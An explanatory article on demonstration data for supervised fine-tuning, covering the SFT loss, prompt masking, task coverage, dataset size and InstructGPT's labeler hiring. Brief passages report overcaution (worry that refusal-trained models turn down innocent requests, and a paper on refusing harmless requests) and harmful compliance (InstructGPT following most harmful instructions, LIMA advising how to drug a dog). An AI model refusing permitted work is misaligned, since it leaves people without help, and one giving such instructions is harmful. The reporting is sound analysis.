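# Demonstration data for supervised fine-tuning: cost, task coverage and the shift to synthetic data

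## What demonstrations are and what training on them does

A demonstration is a prompt together with a good response to it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a language model learns to imitate such responses. This stage of training is a large part of what turns a program that continues text into one that answers requests, and it has been a standard step in building chatbots since about 2022. OpenAI paid people to write the demonstrations for its InstructGPT model that year. As of 2026, other language models generate most demonstrations.

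### One prompt, several continuations

SFT starts from a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text. (A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word.) If a base model is given the words "How to make pizza", several continuations are likely, because web pages continue those words in different ways. The model may complete a headline by adding "for a family of six", add more questions about ingredients or time, or produce a recipe. All three are reasonable predictions, but only the recipe helps someone who wants to make pizza.

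That person wants an answer like this: "Mix 500 g of flour with 325 g of water, yeast and salt. Let the dough rise until it doubles, stretch it, top it, and bake it for about ten minutes in a very hot oven." The prompt and this answer together are a demonstration.

Early GPT models failed in this way. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) reproduces two examples. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model wrote another request to explain gravity to a six-year-old. When asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it finished the sentence in English by adding that the dog crossed the road.

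A base model that answers badly often has the necessary knowledge. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a very large open model from Meta, an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. It correctly named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a deadline in an online gambling law and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped. That comparison mixes the effect of SFT with that of later stages, so a small exercise in the same book is better evidence of what SFT does. It runs SFT on a base model with about one billion parameters, using a public set of demonstrations, and prints the model's answers every 50 training steps. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred steps it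 gives short answers and ends them properly.

### Messages, roles and the chat template

The prompt is everything the model is given before it answers: the user's request, any standing instructions from the developer, and any earlier conversation. The response is what the model should write next. In a multi-turn conversation, requests and responses alternate, and a later request ("now without gluten") may make sense only after an earlier answer.

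A model reads a single string of tokens, so a chat template converts the conversation into one. The template is a fixed rule that puts special marker tokens around each message to show where it begins and ends and which role it belongs to. The three traditional roles are "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. When the model is in use, the software ends the string just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

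So an assistant still predicts the next token, but SFT has changed which tokens are likely after that marker. The marker that closes a message normally counts as part of the response, which is how the model learns when to stop.

### The loss

Training needs a number that says how badly the model currently predicts the demonstrated response. Call the prompt $P$ and the response tokens $r_1, \dots, r_T$. The SFT loss for one demonstration is

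$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(r_t \mid P, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to a token and the logarithm is the natural one. This is the loss of ordinary next-token training with the prompt's own terms left out. Jurafsky and Martin explain the word "supervised" by the data: each prompt comes with a response that somebody has supplied as the right one.

Suppose a response has two tokens, "Mix" and "flour". The model gives "Mix" a probability of 0.5 after the prompt, and "flour" a probability of 0.25 after the prompt and "Mix". The token losses are $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$ and $-\log 0.25 \approx 1.39$, so the loss on the response is their average, about 1.04. The loss would be zero only if the model gave each token a probability of 1.

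One training step adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss. At each position, the probability of the demonstrated token rises and the combined probability of all other tokens falls. The push on the demonstrated token's score is proportional to one minus its probability, so "flour", at 0.25, gets a larger push than "Mix", at 0.5. If the step raised the probability of "Mix" to 0.52 and that of "flour" to 0.28, the loss would fall to about 0.96. Real steps average over many demonstrations and are kept small on purpose. Lambert reports that the peak learning rate (the multiplier on each step) for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was 0.0003 in the original training and 0.00001 in SFT, one-thirtieth as large.

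In the formula, the model predicts each token after the demonstrator's earlier tokens, never after its own. If the model later writes "Mix sand" by mistake, it has to continue from text that the pizza demonstration did not cover. The loss also does not depend on whether the response is true. If the recipe had called for ten hours in the oven, training would still have raised the probability of "hours".

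A training step on one demonstration also changes the answers to other prompts, because the same weights produce all of them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about models that refuse harmless requests, gives an approximation by Ren and Sutherland. To first order, the change in the model's predictions for a second prompt is the product of the learning rate and three factors: the error on the trained example, a measure of how similarly the predictions for the two prompts depend on the weights, and a factor set by the model's current probabilities for the second prompt. A demonstration about pizza should therefore change the answer about focaccia more than the answer about tax returns. Because of this effect, a finite set of examples can teach a general habit of answering, but a bad habit can also spread beyond the examples that contained it.

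### Why the prompt is usually left out

Most SFT code masks prompt tokens, meaning it gives them zero weight in the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons: training on prompts can lead the model to memorise them, and it wastes part of the learning signal because the assistant's job is to answer questions, not predict them. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out that masked tokens still affect the prediction of every response token, and therefore the weight update.

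The evidence that zero is the best prompt weight is weaker than the popularity of that choice suggests. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that for data with short responses, a small prompt weight between 0.01 and 0.5 gave better results on multiple-choice and short-answer tests. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, trained 525 models, using five base models, three datasets and 35 pairs of prompt and response weights. The conventional pair (prompt 0, response 1) never had the best average score for any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best pair beat it by 6.55% on average.

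That figure probably overstates the benefit of the alternatives. It compares one fixed setting with the best of 35, chosen on the same benchmarks used to measure the gain, so part of the gain is due to chance. The gains also range from under 1% to 20%. On individual benchmarks, the best prompt weight was above zero in 43 of 75 cases, and fully masking the prompt worked best in the other 32. Masking looks like a sensible default, but it is worth testing against the alternatives when responses are short.

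Multi-turn conversations contain several responses, so developers must also choose which of them to include in the loss. Lambert describes two common choices, computing the loss on every assistant message or only on the last. NVIDIA used only the last message for the chat data of its 2026 model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) explains that the developers deliberately left some mediocre answers in the earlier turns, so that the model would learn to reply well after them without learning to imitate them. Transcripts from agents, which are models that call tools such as a search engine or a terminal, also contain the tools' output. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that including this output in the loss trains the model to predict the search engine's results as though it had chosen them itself.

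### Comparison data and reinforcement learning

Comparison data consists of a prompt, two or more responses, and a judgment of which is better. Jurafsky and Martin give the question "What is malaria?" with two answers, one quoting a health agency's description and one professing ignorance; the judge prefers the first. A judge can recognise a good answer without being able to write one, and ranking four answers yields six pairs. Unlike demonstrations, comparisons also include an explicit example of what to avoid. They are usually used to train a second model, the reward model, which scores each response and never has to reproduce the text. If the preferred response scores $s_c$ and the rejected one $s_r$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(s_c - s_r)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 0.69 when they are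 equal and falls to 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses instead of copying supplied ones, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from a reward model or from a verifier, which is a program, model or person that accepts or rejects a response. For code, the verifier can be a set of tests. In the main RL stage of *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the model wrote 16 attempts at each prompt. RL can only reinforce what the model already does some of the time. If it answers "How to make pizza" with more headlines in all 16 attempts, there is nothing good to reward. This is the main reason for running SFT first, although Lambert notes that current base models can improve at some mathematics problems through RL alone.

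### The place of SFT in 2026

InstructGPT's training used demonstrations first, then comparisons, then RL (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). SFT still comes early in most training recipes, but by 2026 it also appears at other stages.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes training separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, each with SFT and then RL. The developers then combine more than ten of these specialists into one final model by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and teacher models supply their own probabilities for each token. NVIDIA used SFT, then RL, then two rounds of this distillation, and several of the teachers had further SFT in their own training. NVIDIA's first SFT stage was large, at roughly 70 billion tokens based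 on the stated sequence lengths and counts, if every sequence was full.

In Meta's Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion parameters for home computers, the boundary between pre-training and SFT is blurred. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports that worked problem solutions and agent demonstrations are already included in "mid-training", the phase between ordinary pre-training and SFT. A checkpoint from just before SFT may therefore no longer be a base model in the strict sense, and may well answer a question rather than just continue the text. SFT then teaches the model answer formats, instruction following and a reasoning style, with about one pass over each dataset. On-policy distillation comes next, and the developers found that RL went better after it than straight after SFT.

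SFT can also follow RL. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses it this way to add specific information to a small model, but reports that imitating outside text can pull the model away from the kind of response it had learned to produce reliably for itself. It averages the weights from before and after SFT to keep some of both. Some open reasoning models use SFT alone. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists among them the first version of Sky-T1, which was trained on the output of a stronger model. Such training is a form of distillation, and *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) derives the SFT loss directly from the distillation objective.

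### Who supplies the responses

SFT makes the supplied response more probable whether or not it is good, so the source of the responses matters a great deal. Lambert observes that models can recover from some noise in the SFT data when more training follows. If training stops at SFT, there is no later stage to correct the errors.

Demonstrations come from four main sources: paid writers, volunteers, dialogue and answers already on the internet, and stronger models. The sources can be compared on cost, coverage and quality. Cost is the amount spent per usable example, including the expense of checking examples and of those thrown away. Coverage is how much of the range of tasks, subjects, languages and formats the model will have to handle is included in the data. Quality matters because the model will learn to produce similar responses.

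## Which tasks the examples must cover, and how many are needed

A developer first has to decide which prompts need a written response. Once a base model has learned to answer at all, it can handle many requests, but it gets others wrong unless the training set contains something similar. The choice therefore depends on what people will ask and how far the model generalises from its training examples.

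### What OpenAI's customers asked for

For InstructGPT, OpenAI could look at real prompts that customers were already typing into early versions of the model on the Playground, a web page for trying out its models. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers sort such prompts into ten categories. The requests in the right-hand column paraphrase examples that the researchers invented to resemble real ones.

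| Category | Share of prompts | A typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a short story about a bear at the beach |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ten science fiction books |
| Chat | 8.4% | Play a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Put this sentence into Spanish |
| Summarization | 4.2% | Summarise this text for a second-grader |
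| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic this text is |
| Other | 3.5% | An unclear fragment |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Give the moral of this story, supplied below |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in this article |

These shares describe the prompts in the comparison data, not those in the demonstrations. Customers supplied about 80% of the training prompts for comparisons but only 11% of those for demonstrations; labelers wrote the rest. The tags also differ between the two sets. For example, labelers marked 6.9% of the comparison prompts as sensitive, but only 0.9% of the demonstration prompts. OpenAI also dropped prompts that shared a long opening and took at most 200 from any one user, so a business that sent the same request thousands of times has little effect on the shares.

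### A million examples of other tasks

By 2022, many ready-made training examples already existed in FLAN and T0, which were collections of public datasets for language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, with a written instruction added to each task. Ouyang and colleagues trained the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on about a million examples from each collection and compared the results with the same model trained on their own set of about 13,000 demonstrations.

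The FLAN and T0 models beat plain GPT-3, but only matched GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt in front of each request. On customers' prompts, labelers preferred the final InstructGPT model to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Those two figures overstate the benefit of the demonstrations, because the final model was also trained with comparisons and RL. GPT-3 after SFT alone is a fairer comparison. Labelers preferred the FLAN model to it only 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8%, even though the FLAN and T0 training sets were more than 70 times as large as its set of 13,000 examples.

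The researchers think the main reason is that the big collections covered the wrong tasks. Public datasets favour tasks that a program can score, mostly classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what customers wanted. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Public datasets also tend to lack the variety of inputs that real users produce.

That seems right, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of how the answers were written. Answers in the public collections are often a label or a short phrase, so a model trained on them might be able to write a good story and still lose because it stops after one sentence. The test prompts also came from the same Playground as some of the training prompts, which helped the model trained on OpenAI's own set. Whichever factor mattered more, extra volume did not make up for the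 mismatch with real use. The researchers thought the broadest model would need both types of data.

### What the 2022 mix would miss today

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations, held between May 2024 and June 2025, into 24 categories. Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring and ideas, stayed at roughly 29% of messages. Writing fell from 36% in July 2024 to 24% a year later, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. Tutoring alone made up 10.2% of messages, programming 4.2% and mathematical calculation 3%.

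These categories do not line up neatly with OpenAI's older ones, and the people differ as well. The customers of 2022 were mostly developers who had come off a waitlist, whereas the later sample covers ordinary consumers. Even so, some holes are plain:

- Tutoring has no category of its own in the 2022 table. A few tutoring requests may sit under chat or question answering, but a one-shot answer about derivatives is poor practice for helping a pupil who keeps making the same mistake.
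- About two-thirds of ChatGPT's writing requests ask for changes to text that the user supplies, such as editing, translating or summarising. In the 2022 table, generation outweighs rewriting and summarization by about four to one.
- Code made up a tiny minority of InstructGPT's training data.
- InstructGPT handled only text. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), making, analysing and finding images and other media reached 7.8% of ChatGPT messages in the second quarter of 2026, and was the fastest-growing use.
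- InstructGPT's data was over 96% English. By mid-2026 more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly wrote in another language, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports.

A developer should not simply copy the newer shares either. The data behind OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, leaves out company accounts and the coding agent Codex, so someone building a coding agent would learn very little from it. OpenAI also warns that the data probably understates business and technical use.

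Public chat logs show yet another mix of tasks. WildChat collects conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to a chatbot. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) applied OpenAI's categories to 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia. Practical guidance made up 14.7% of them, against 28.8% in OpenAI's global data, while self-expression made up 16.7%, against 7.5%, and requests to produce something made up 74.8%, against 39.8%. In June 2025 self-expression reached 60% of the month's Australian conversations, which looks more like a change in who was using the free service than a change in Australians generally. Because few such logs are public, open training sets often borrow prompts from WildChat, and so share its skew.

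### Requests that share a label

Even a perfect table of tasks doesn't fully specify what the examples must cover, because requests for the same task can vary widely. One person might paste in a short news article and ask for the gist. Another might paste in a forty-page lease in Polish and, after two earlier questions about it, ask for a summary in three bullet points with no legal terms. These requests differ in subject, language, length, number of turns, explicit constraints and difficulty. For some requests, whatever the task, a good response is a refusal.

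InstructGPT's known weaknesses show how gaps can arise along these dimensions. The model could often follow instructions in other languages despite having little such training data, but it also often replied in English. It tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training set had too few prompts with false premises for the model to learn to object.

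The model also did worse on prompts with several constraints at once, such as a request for a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, but here the cause is harder to identify. Because 25.6% of the demonstration prompts carried an explicit constraint, a developer who checked only that tag would have seen no gap. The set may have had many prompts with one constraint but few with three. Or the set may have been adequate and the task hard for GPT-3, since some single constraints, such as an exact number of sentences, also caused trouble.

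The length of responses is worth checking separately, because the model learns from them how much to write. Half of InstructGPT's demonstrations for labeler-written prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, or about 14 words. Short answers were right for many of those prompts, but such short examples did little to train the model to write a report.

To teach a model when to refuse, the examples must include both harmful requests that are refused and similar but harmless requests that are answered. OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and the resulting models followed most harmful instructions. Including refusals without the similar harmless requests is also a mistake. Ouyang and colleagues worried in 2022 that models trained to refuse would start turning down innocent requests.

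Some failures that look like gaps in task coverage have other causes. InstructGPT hedged at length over simple questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin. The researchers had told labelers to reward humility and suspected that they had rewarded it too much. Adding more simple questions would not help if the same labelers judged the answers by the same instructions.

### Finding the gaps

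The most direct way to check coverage is to tag prompts. A person or a model gives each prompt labels from a fixed list, and the developer compares each label's share of the training set with its share of actual use. If tutoring makes up 10% of use but 1% of the examples, it is an obvious candidate for more data.

Tagging conversations works only as well as the list of tags. When Ma and colleagues sorted work-related conversations into 332 work activities, the most common label was "unclear", at 18.7%. Broad labels, on the other hand, group very different needs together. Another paper with the short title *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) examined 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It grouped the conversations by topic without choosing the topics beforehand, and found needs, such as religion and earning money online, that a fixed list had put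 into generic categories.

This second method is usually called clustering. Software turns each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar prompts getting similar numbers, and then groups prompts whose numbers are close. The developer looks for groups with many user prompts and few training examples. Someone still has to work out what the prompts in each group have in common, which may be a turn of phrase or a language rather than the skill a good answer requires.

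Neither method shows whether the model fails on the missing prompts. A developer needs a test set to find out, and the score depends on how the prompts are divided. If a recipe website sends hundreds of prompts built from one template and the developer divides all prompts at random, some of the website's prompts land in training and others in the test, and the model gets a high score for a use it was in effect trained on. Ouyang and colleagues therefore divided the data by user, so that no user's prompts appeared in both sets and the test measured how the model does for a new customer.

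A split by user cannot measure how the model does for a new kind of customer, though. OpenAI's waitlist had started with its own employees and spread through their networks, so the split would not have revealed much about people unlike anyone on it.

### How many tasks, and how many examples

Training a model on more kinds of tasks helps it with tasks outside the training set. In the 2021 experiments that introduced FLAN, Google researchers held back three groups of tasks, including commonsense reasoning and answering factual questions from memory, and trained models on between one and seven other groups. Performance on the held-back groups generally rose with the number of training groups and had not levelled off at seven. The failure of FLAN's data with OpenAI's customers is therefore no argument against variety, because FLAN's tasks, though varied, excluded most of what those customers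 wanted.

Evidence on how many examples are needed is harder to summarise. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations for Llama 2, its 2023 model, at 27,540 because it found that tens of thousands of good ones were enough. It had earlier set aside millions of examples from other sources and got better results from the smaller set. Stopping also let Meta put more of its labelers' time into comparisons, so the figure reflects its spending priorities as much as a limit on how many demonstrations are useful.

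Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used far fewer examples in *LIMA*. They trained the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model at the time, on 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. Of these examples, 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for fiction and 50 from a research dataset. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts and a uniform style of response.

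On 300 test prompts, people judged LIMA's response as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, the figure was 65%. LIMA also tended to beat the same base model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, which an OpenAI model generated.

This is a remarkable result for 1,000 examples, but there are reasons to discount it somewhat. The percentages include ties, so people strictly preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases. Members of the team wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and they acknowledge that the people writing training and test prompts had enough contact to share some assumptions. People also judged which answer was better overall, so clear and pleasant writing counted as well as correctness.

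The same paper includes smaller experiments, called ablations, in which the researchers changed one feature of the data and measured the effect. They used a 7-billion-parameter model and had GPT-3.5 score each response for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

The researchers first tested variety. Training on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers gave clearly better results than training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, which all answer "how to" questions. Both sources were well written, but the researchers acknowledge that the sources differ in more than variety. To test quality, they removed the filters on the Stack Exchange answers, and the score fell by about half a point. Finally, to test quantity, they increased the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples up to sixteenfold, and the score stayed flat.

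That last result is too narrow to prove that quantity does not matter, though people often cite it as proof. Every additional example came from the same website and passed through the same filter, so the larger sets added little that was new. A grader looking for helpfulness could also easily miss an improvement in, say, arithmetic.

The paper's most useful finding may be how few examples the model needed to improve at tasks missing from its training data. LIMA was trained without any conversations, and in 6 out of 10 test conversations it failed to follow the request within three exchanges. After the researchers added 30 conversations, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures dropped from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. After they added six examples with a required structure, such as a product page with named sections, the model could write a marketing plan with the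 requested headings, though its training data contained no marketing plans. The paper shows only a few such outputs, so this is more of an illustration than a measurement.

Refusals were harder to teach with few examples. After training on 13 examples of refusing all or part of a request, LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worst when the bad intent was implicit. When asked how to drug a neighbour's barking dog without anyone noticing, it recommended an antihistamine and gave instructions. Learning when to refuse is harder than learning how to phrase a refusal, because it takes judgment about many different situations.

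### Does SFT only teach style?

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough for the later training.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, put this to a test with right and wrong answers. (All three did the work at Scale AI, which sells training data, and so had some interest in the outcome.) They trained base models from the Llama and Mistral families on growing sets of examples, up to 10,000 or as many as each dataset held, for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require combining several facts. Accuracy $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

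$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. To see what such a curve means, suppose $b$ were 5. Doubling the set would multiply accuracy by $2^{1/5} \approx 1.15$, taking a model from 40% to 46%, and the next doubling would take it to about 53%. Each equal step costs more examples than the one before, and the formula must break down at some point because accuracy cannot pass 100%. Still, the curves had not gone flat within the range the researchers tried, and they were most regular for mathematics, coding and multi-step questions.

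In one experiment, they trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems with worked solutions. On GSM8K, a standard test of such problems, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the mathematics version 46.5%. But GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time when it compared the two models' responses using LIMA's own judging instructions, so a developer relying on such comparisons would have picked the model that was much worse at these problems.

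The researchers then sorted the wrong answers by type. Format errors mostly disappeared after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept declining, which is good evidence that the two respond differently to additional examples. The evidence is weaker for their further claim that total mistakes follow reasoning errors more closely than format errors. In mathematics the correlations ($r^2$) were 0.98 for reasoning errors and 0.93 for format errors, and that difference is too small to support much when the comparison covers only a few training sizes.

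None of this fully settles the hypothesis, partly because "knowledge" and "capabilities" are loose terms. Did the mathematics examples teach the model to reason, or did they make it easier to use an ability it had? Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition that avoids the question. They measure a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of $\delta$ on it. If the program may also use a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity is

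$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

where $T$ is the task and $P_\theta$ is the program with access to the model. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks need a very long program on their own but a short one given a pretrained model. A program here can be a prompt, a small change to the weights, or a compressed set of demonstrations with the code to train on them.

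Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that adapts a model to perform a task at a given level, but any program that works sets an upper limit. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes adapted a model to strong performance on some tasks. Pretraining alone made the best performance reachable, but typically only with a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, a far shorter program reached the same performance.

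This supports a version of the hypothesis, but it doesn't establish how large the dataset must be, because the measure counts only the length of the finished program and leaves out whatever was used to find it. A developer might need 100,000 examples to find a change to the weights that fits into 151 kilobytes.

When planning a dataset, it helps to separate habits from skills. Habits include answering instead of continuing the prompt, stopping at the end, keeping to a format and staying on topic over several turns. Tens or hundreds of examples can teach much of this behavior. Skills such as mathematics, coding and answering multi-step questions keep improving with thousands of examples, the most that Raghavendra and colleagues tested. The boundary also depends on the base model, and small sets of long worked solutions have since had large effects on strong base models. But datasets have generally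 grown. The first SFT stage of NVIDIA's 2026 model used roughly 70 billion tokens, more than 90,000 times the size of LIMA's whole set.

### Taking parts of the mixture away

Once a set covers many tasks, a developer can test what each part contributes by removing it and training again. The Allen Institute for AI did this in 2024 for Tülu 3, whose SFT set had close to a million examples. Removing the mathematics data lowered mathematics scores most. Removing the safety data lowered safety scores but had little effect on most other abilities. Removing the WildChat conversations slightly lowered scores on most tests. The institute also trained on random fractions of the set and found that the average score kept rising as more of the set was used, up to the whole set. School mathematics scores rose substantially, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell.

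In a removal test, a model might do worse just because it was trained on fewer examples. *Rescuing Your Pruning* (2026), a study of a model that reads images as well as text, controls for this by comparing the removal of each category with the removal of the same number of examples at random. Removing a category hurt the matching ability more than the random cut did, most visibly for questions about scanned documents when text-reading examples were removed. Without examples of locating objects in a picture, the model's accuracy on that task fell below 10%, which was lower than before the training began. General and reasoning abilities held up in every run. If a category is missing from the set, training on the other categories may therefore weaken an ability the model already had.

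Training examples do not always help most on the tests they resemble. *Fully Open Meditron* (2026) describes an open set of medical training data with three main components. Removing questions based on clinical guidelines slightly raised the average on multiple-choice medical exams, from 53.77 to 54.34, and hardly affected preference for the model's answers to open-ended clinical questions. Removing exam-style questions lowered the score for those open-ended answers the most, from 79.6 to 73.4. Removing the synthetic patient cases, which the developers had designed for open-ended use, lowered it less, to 75.5. The developers concluded that no single mixture was best for exams, clinical conversation and general instruction following together.

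The choice of examples within a category matters too. The recipe for *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters, picks mathematics examples by a weighted score of four measurements. Leaving length out of the score lowered results by 5 points on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, and by about 3 on the 2025 one. Leaving out a measure of how much the prompt helps to predict the response mainly lowered results on a test of following explicit instructions, by 2 points. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so 5 points is only one and a half problems. The ranking of the four measurements is therefore less certain than the finding that selection has an effect.

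Software can also search for the proportions. *FastMix* (2026) treats each category's share of the data as a number to adjust during training, like the model's weights. With eight categories of SFT data and a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the search took 2.2 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 116 for an older method. Such a search can only rebalance the categories it is given, so it will not detect a missing one, such as examples in Polish.

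### Allocating 10,000 demonstrations

Suppose a small team building a general text assistant can afford 10,000 demonstrations. It first allocates them in proportion to expected use, then adjusts the allocation and keeps 1,000 examples in reserve. The figures below are invented, though the expected use is loosely based on ChatGPT's.

| Task | Expected use | Proportional allocation | First batch |
|---|---|---|---|
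| Editing, translating, summarising | 20% | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Writing new text | 10% | 1,000 | 900 |
| Factual questions | 22% | 2,200 | 1,200 |
| Advice and ideas | 23% | 2,300 | 1,500 |
| Tutoring | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Code, mathematics, data | 10% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Conversation and role play | 4% | 400 | 300 |
| Requests to refuse, false premises | 1% | 100 | 600 |
| Held in reserve | – | – | 1,000 |
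| Total | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Code and mathematics get double their share because those skills keep improving with more examples. Factual questions get just over half their share, since the model mostly needs to learn how to present what it knows. Refusals and false premises are rare, but they get six times their share because 100 examples would be too few to cover so many different situations. The team includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones among the 600. Within each row, it spreads the examples over languages, subjects, lengths and numbers of turns.

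After training on the first batch, the team tests the model on 800 prompts from people whose prompts it did not use in training. In the editing row the model fails on 26 of 160 prompts, or 16%, which is close to its average elsewhere. Nothing stands out. Then someone counts the constraints in each editing prompt:

| Editing prompts in the test | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
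| No constraint or one | 120 | 10 | 8% |
| Two or more | 40 | 16 | 40% |

With only 40 prompts, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 55%, but even the low end is well above 8%. The team then checks the training set and finds that only 30 of its 1,500 editing demonstrations, or 2%, have two or more constraints, compared with 25% of the test prompts. A high failure rate and a low share of the training data together suggest a gap in coverage. If the training share had also been 25%, the team would have had more reason to suspect bad responses or a task beyond the base model, and should have read some of the demonstrations before ordering more.

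The team uses 400 of the reserve for new editing prompts with two to five constraints each, written without reference to the test prompts. Multi-constraint editing then makes up 430 of the 1,900 examples, or about 23%. For comparison, the team uses another 400 of the reserve for demonstrations from all the tasks in their existing proportions, and trains a second copy of the model with those instead. It then tests both copies on new prompts from new users. If failures on multi-constraint editing drop to 15% with the targeted examples and only to 36% with the general ones, missing coverage was very likely the problem. If both copies end up near 36%, the targeted examples helped little, and the team has only 200 of the reserve left for something else.

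## Paying people to write demonstrations: the InstructGPT method and prices since

In 2022, developers usually paid people to write demonstrations for the tasks they had chosen. OpenAI published an unusually full account of how it did this for InstructGPT. The cost of that dataset takes some work to calculate, and is probably lower than the figure people tend to repeat.

### Choosing the labelers

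OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and the data company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues picked them from a larger pool using four criteria:

- how often the candidate agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings
- how often the candidate agreed with the researchers' ranking of several model responses to the same prompt
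- how well the candidate wrote demonstrations for a small set of sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7
- which topics and cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge sensitive speech about

The researchers aimed for 75% agreement on the first two and a score of 6 on the third, but treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice by judgment. OpenAI used the fourth because it wanted a team that could recognise offence against many different groups but, for legal reasons, could not hire people by demographic group.

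Only one of the four criteria tested writing, and only on sensitive prompts. None tested whether a candidate could solve an equation or read a contract. That was reasonable for a model whose customers mostly wanted stories, lists and short answers, but a lab hiring on the same criteria in 2026 would get few people whose demonstrations could improve its model.

It is hard to tell how much the screening achieved. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them, to check whether people who had produced no training data liked the model too. These labelers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, against 72.6% for the screened group. The figures don't suggest that screening made labelers more consistent, but they don't show that it failed either, because its main purpose was to find people who handle sensitive prompts well, which agreement on rankings doesn't measure.

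The InstructGPT labelers are often described as highly educated, with about 90% holding a degree, based on a voluntary survey that 19 of them answered. Ten gave an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, seven a master's and two a high school diploma. The team had 40 labelers, so the share of graduates could be from 43% to 95%, depending on the 21 who didn't reply. The survey also has some bearing on wages, because 22% of those who gave a nationality were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and only 17% American.

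### Instructions and a chat room

Much of the method came from an earlier OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts. In that project, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers first did the task themselves, then gave new labelers paid training on examples the researchers had already judged. They kept the labelers who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. They paid by the hour rather than by the comparison. They also ran a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements on video calls.

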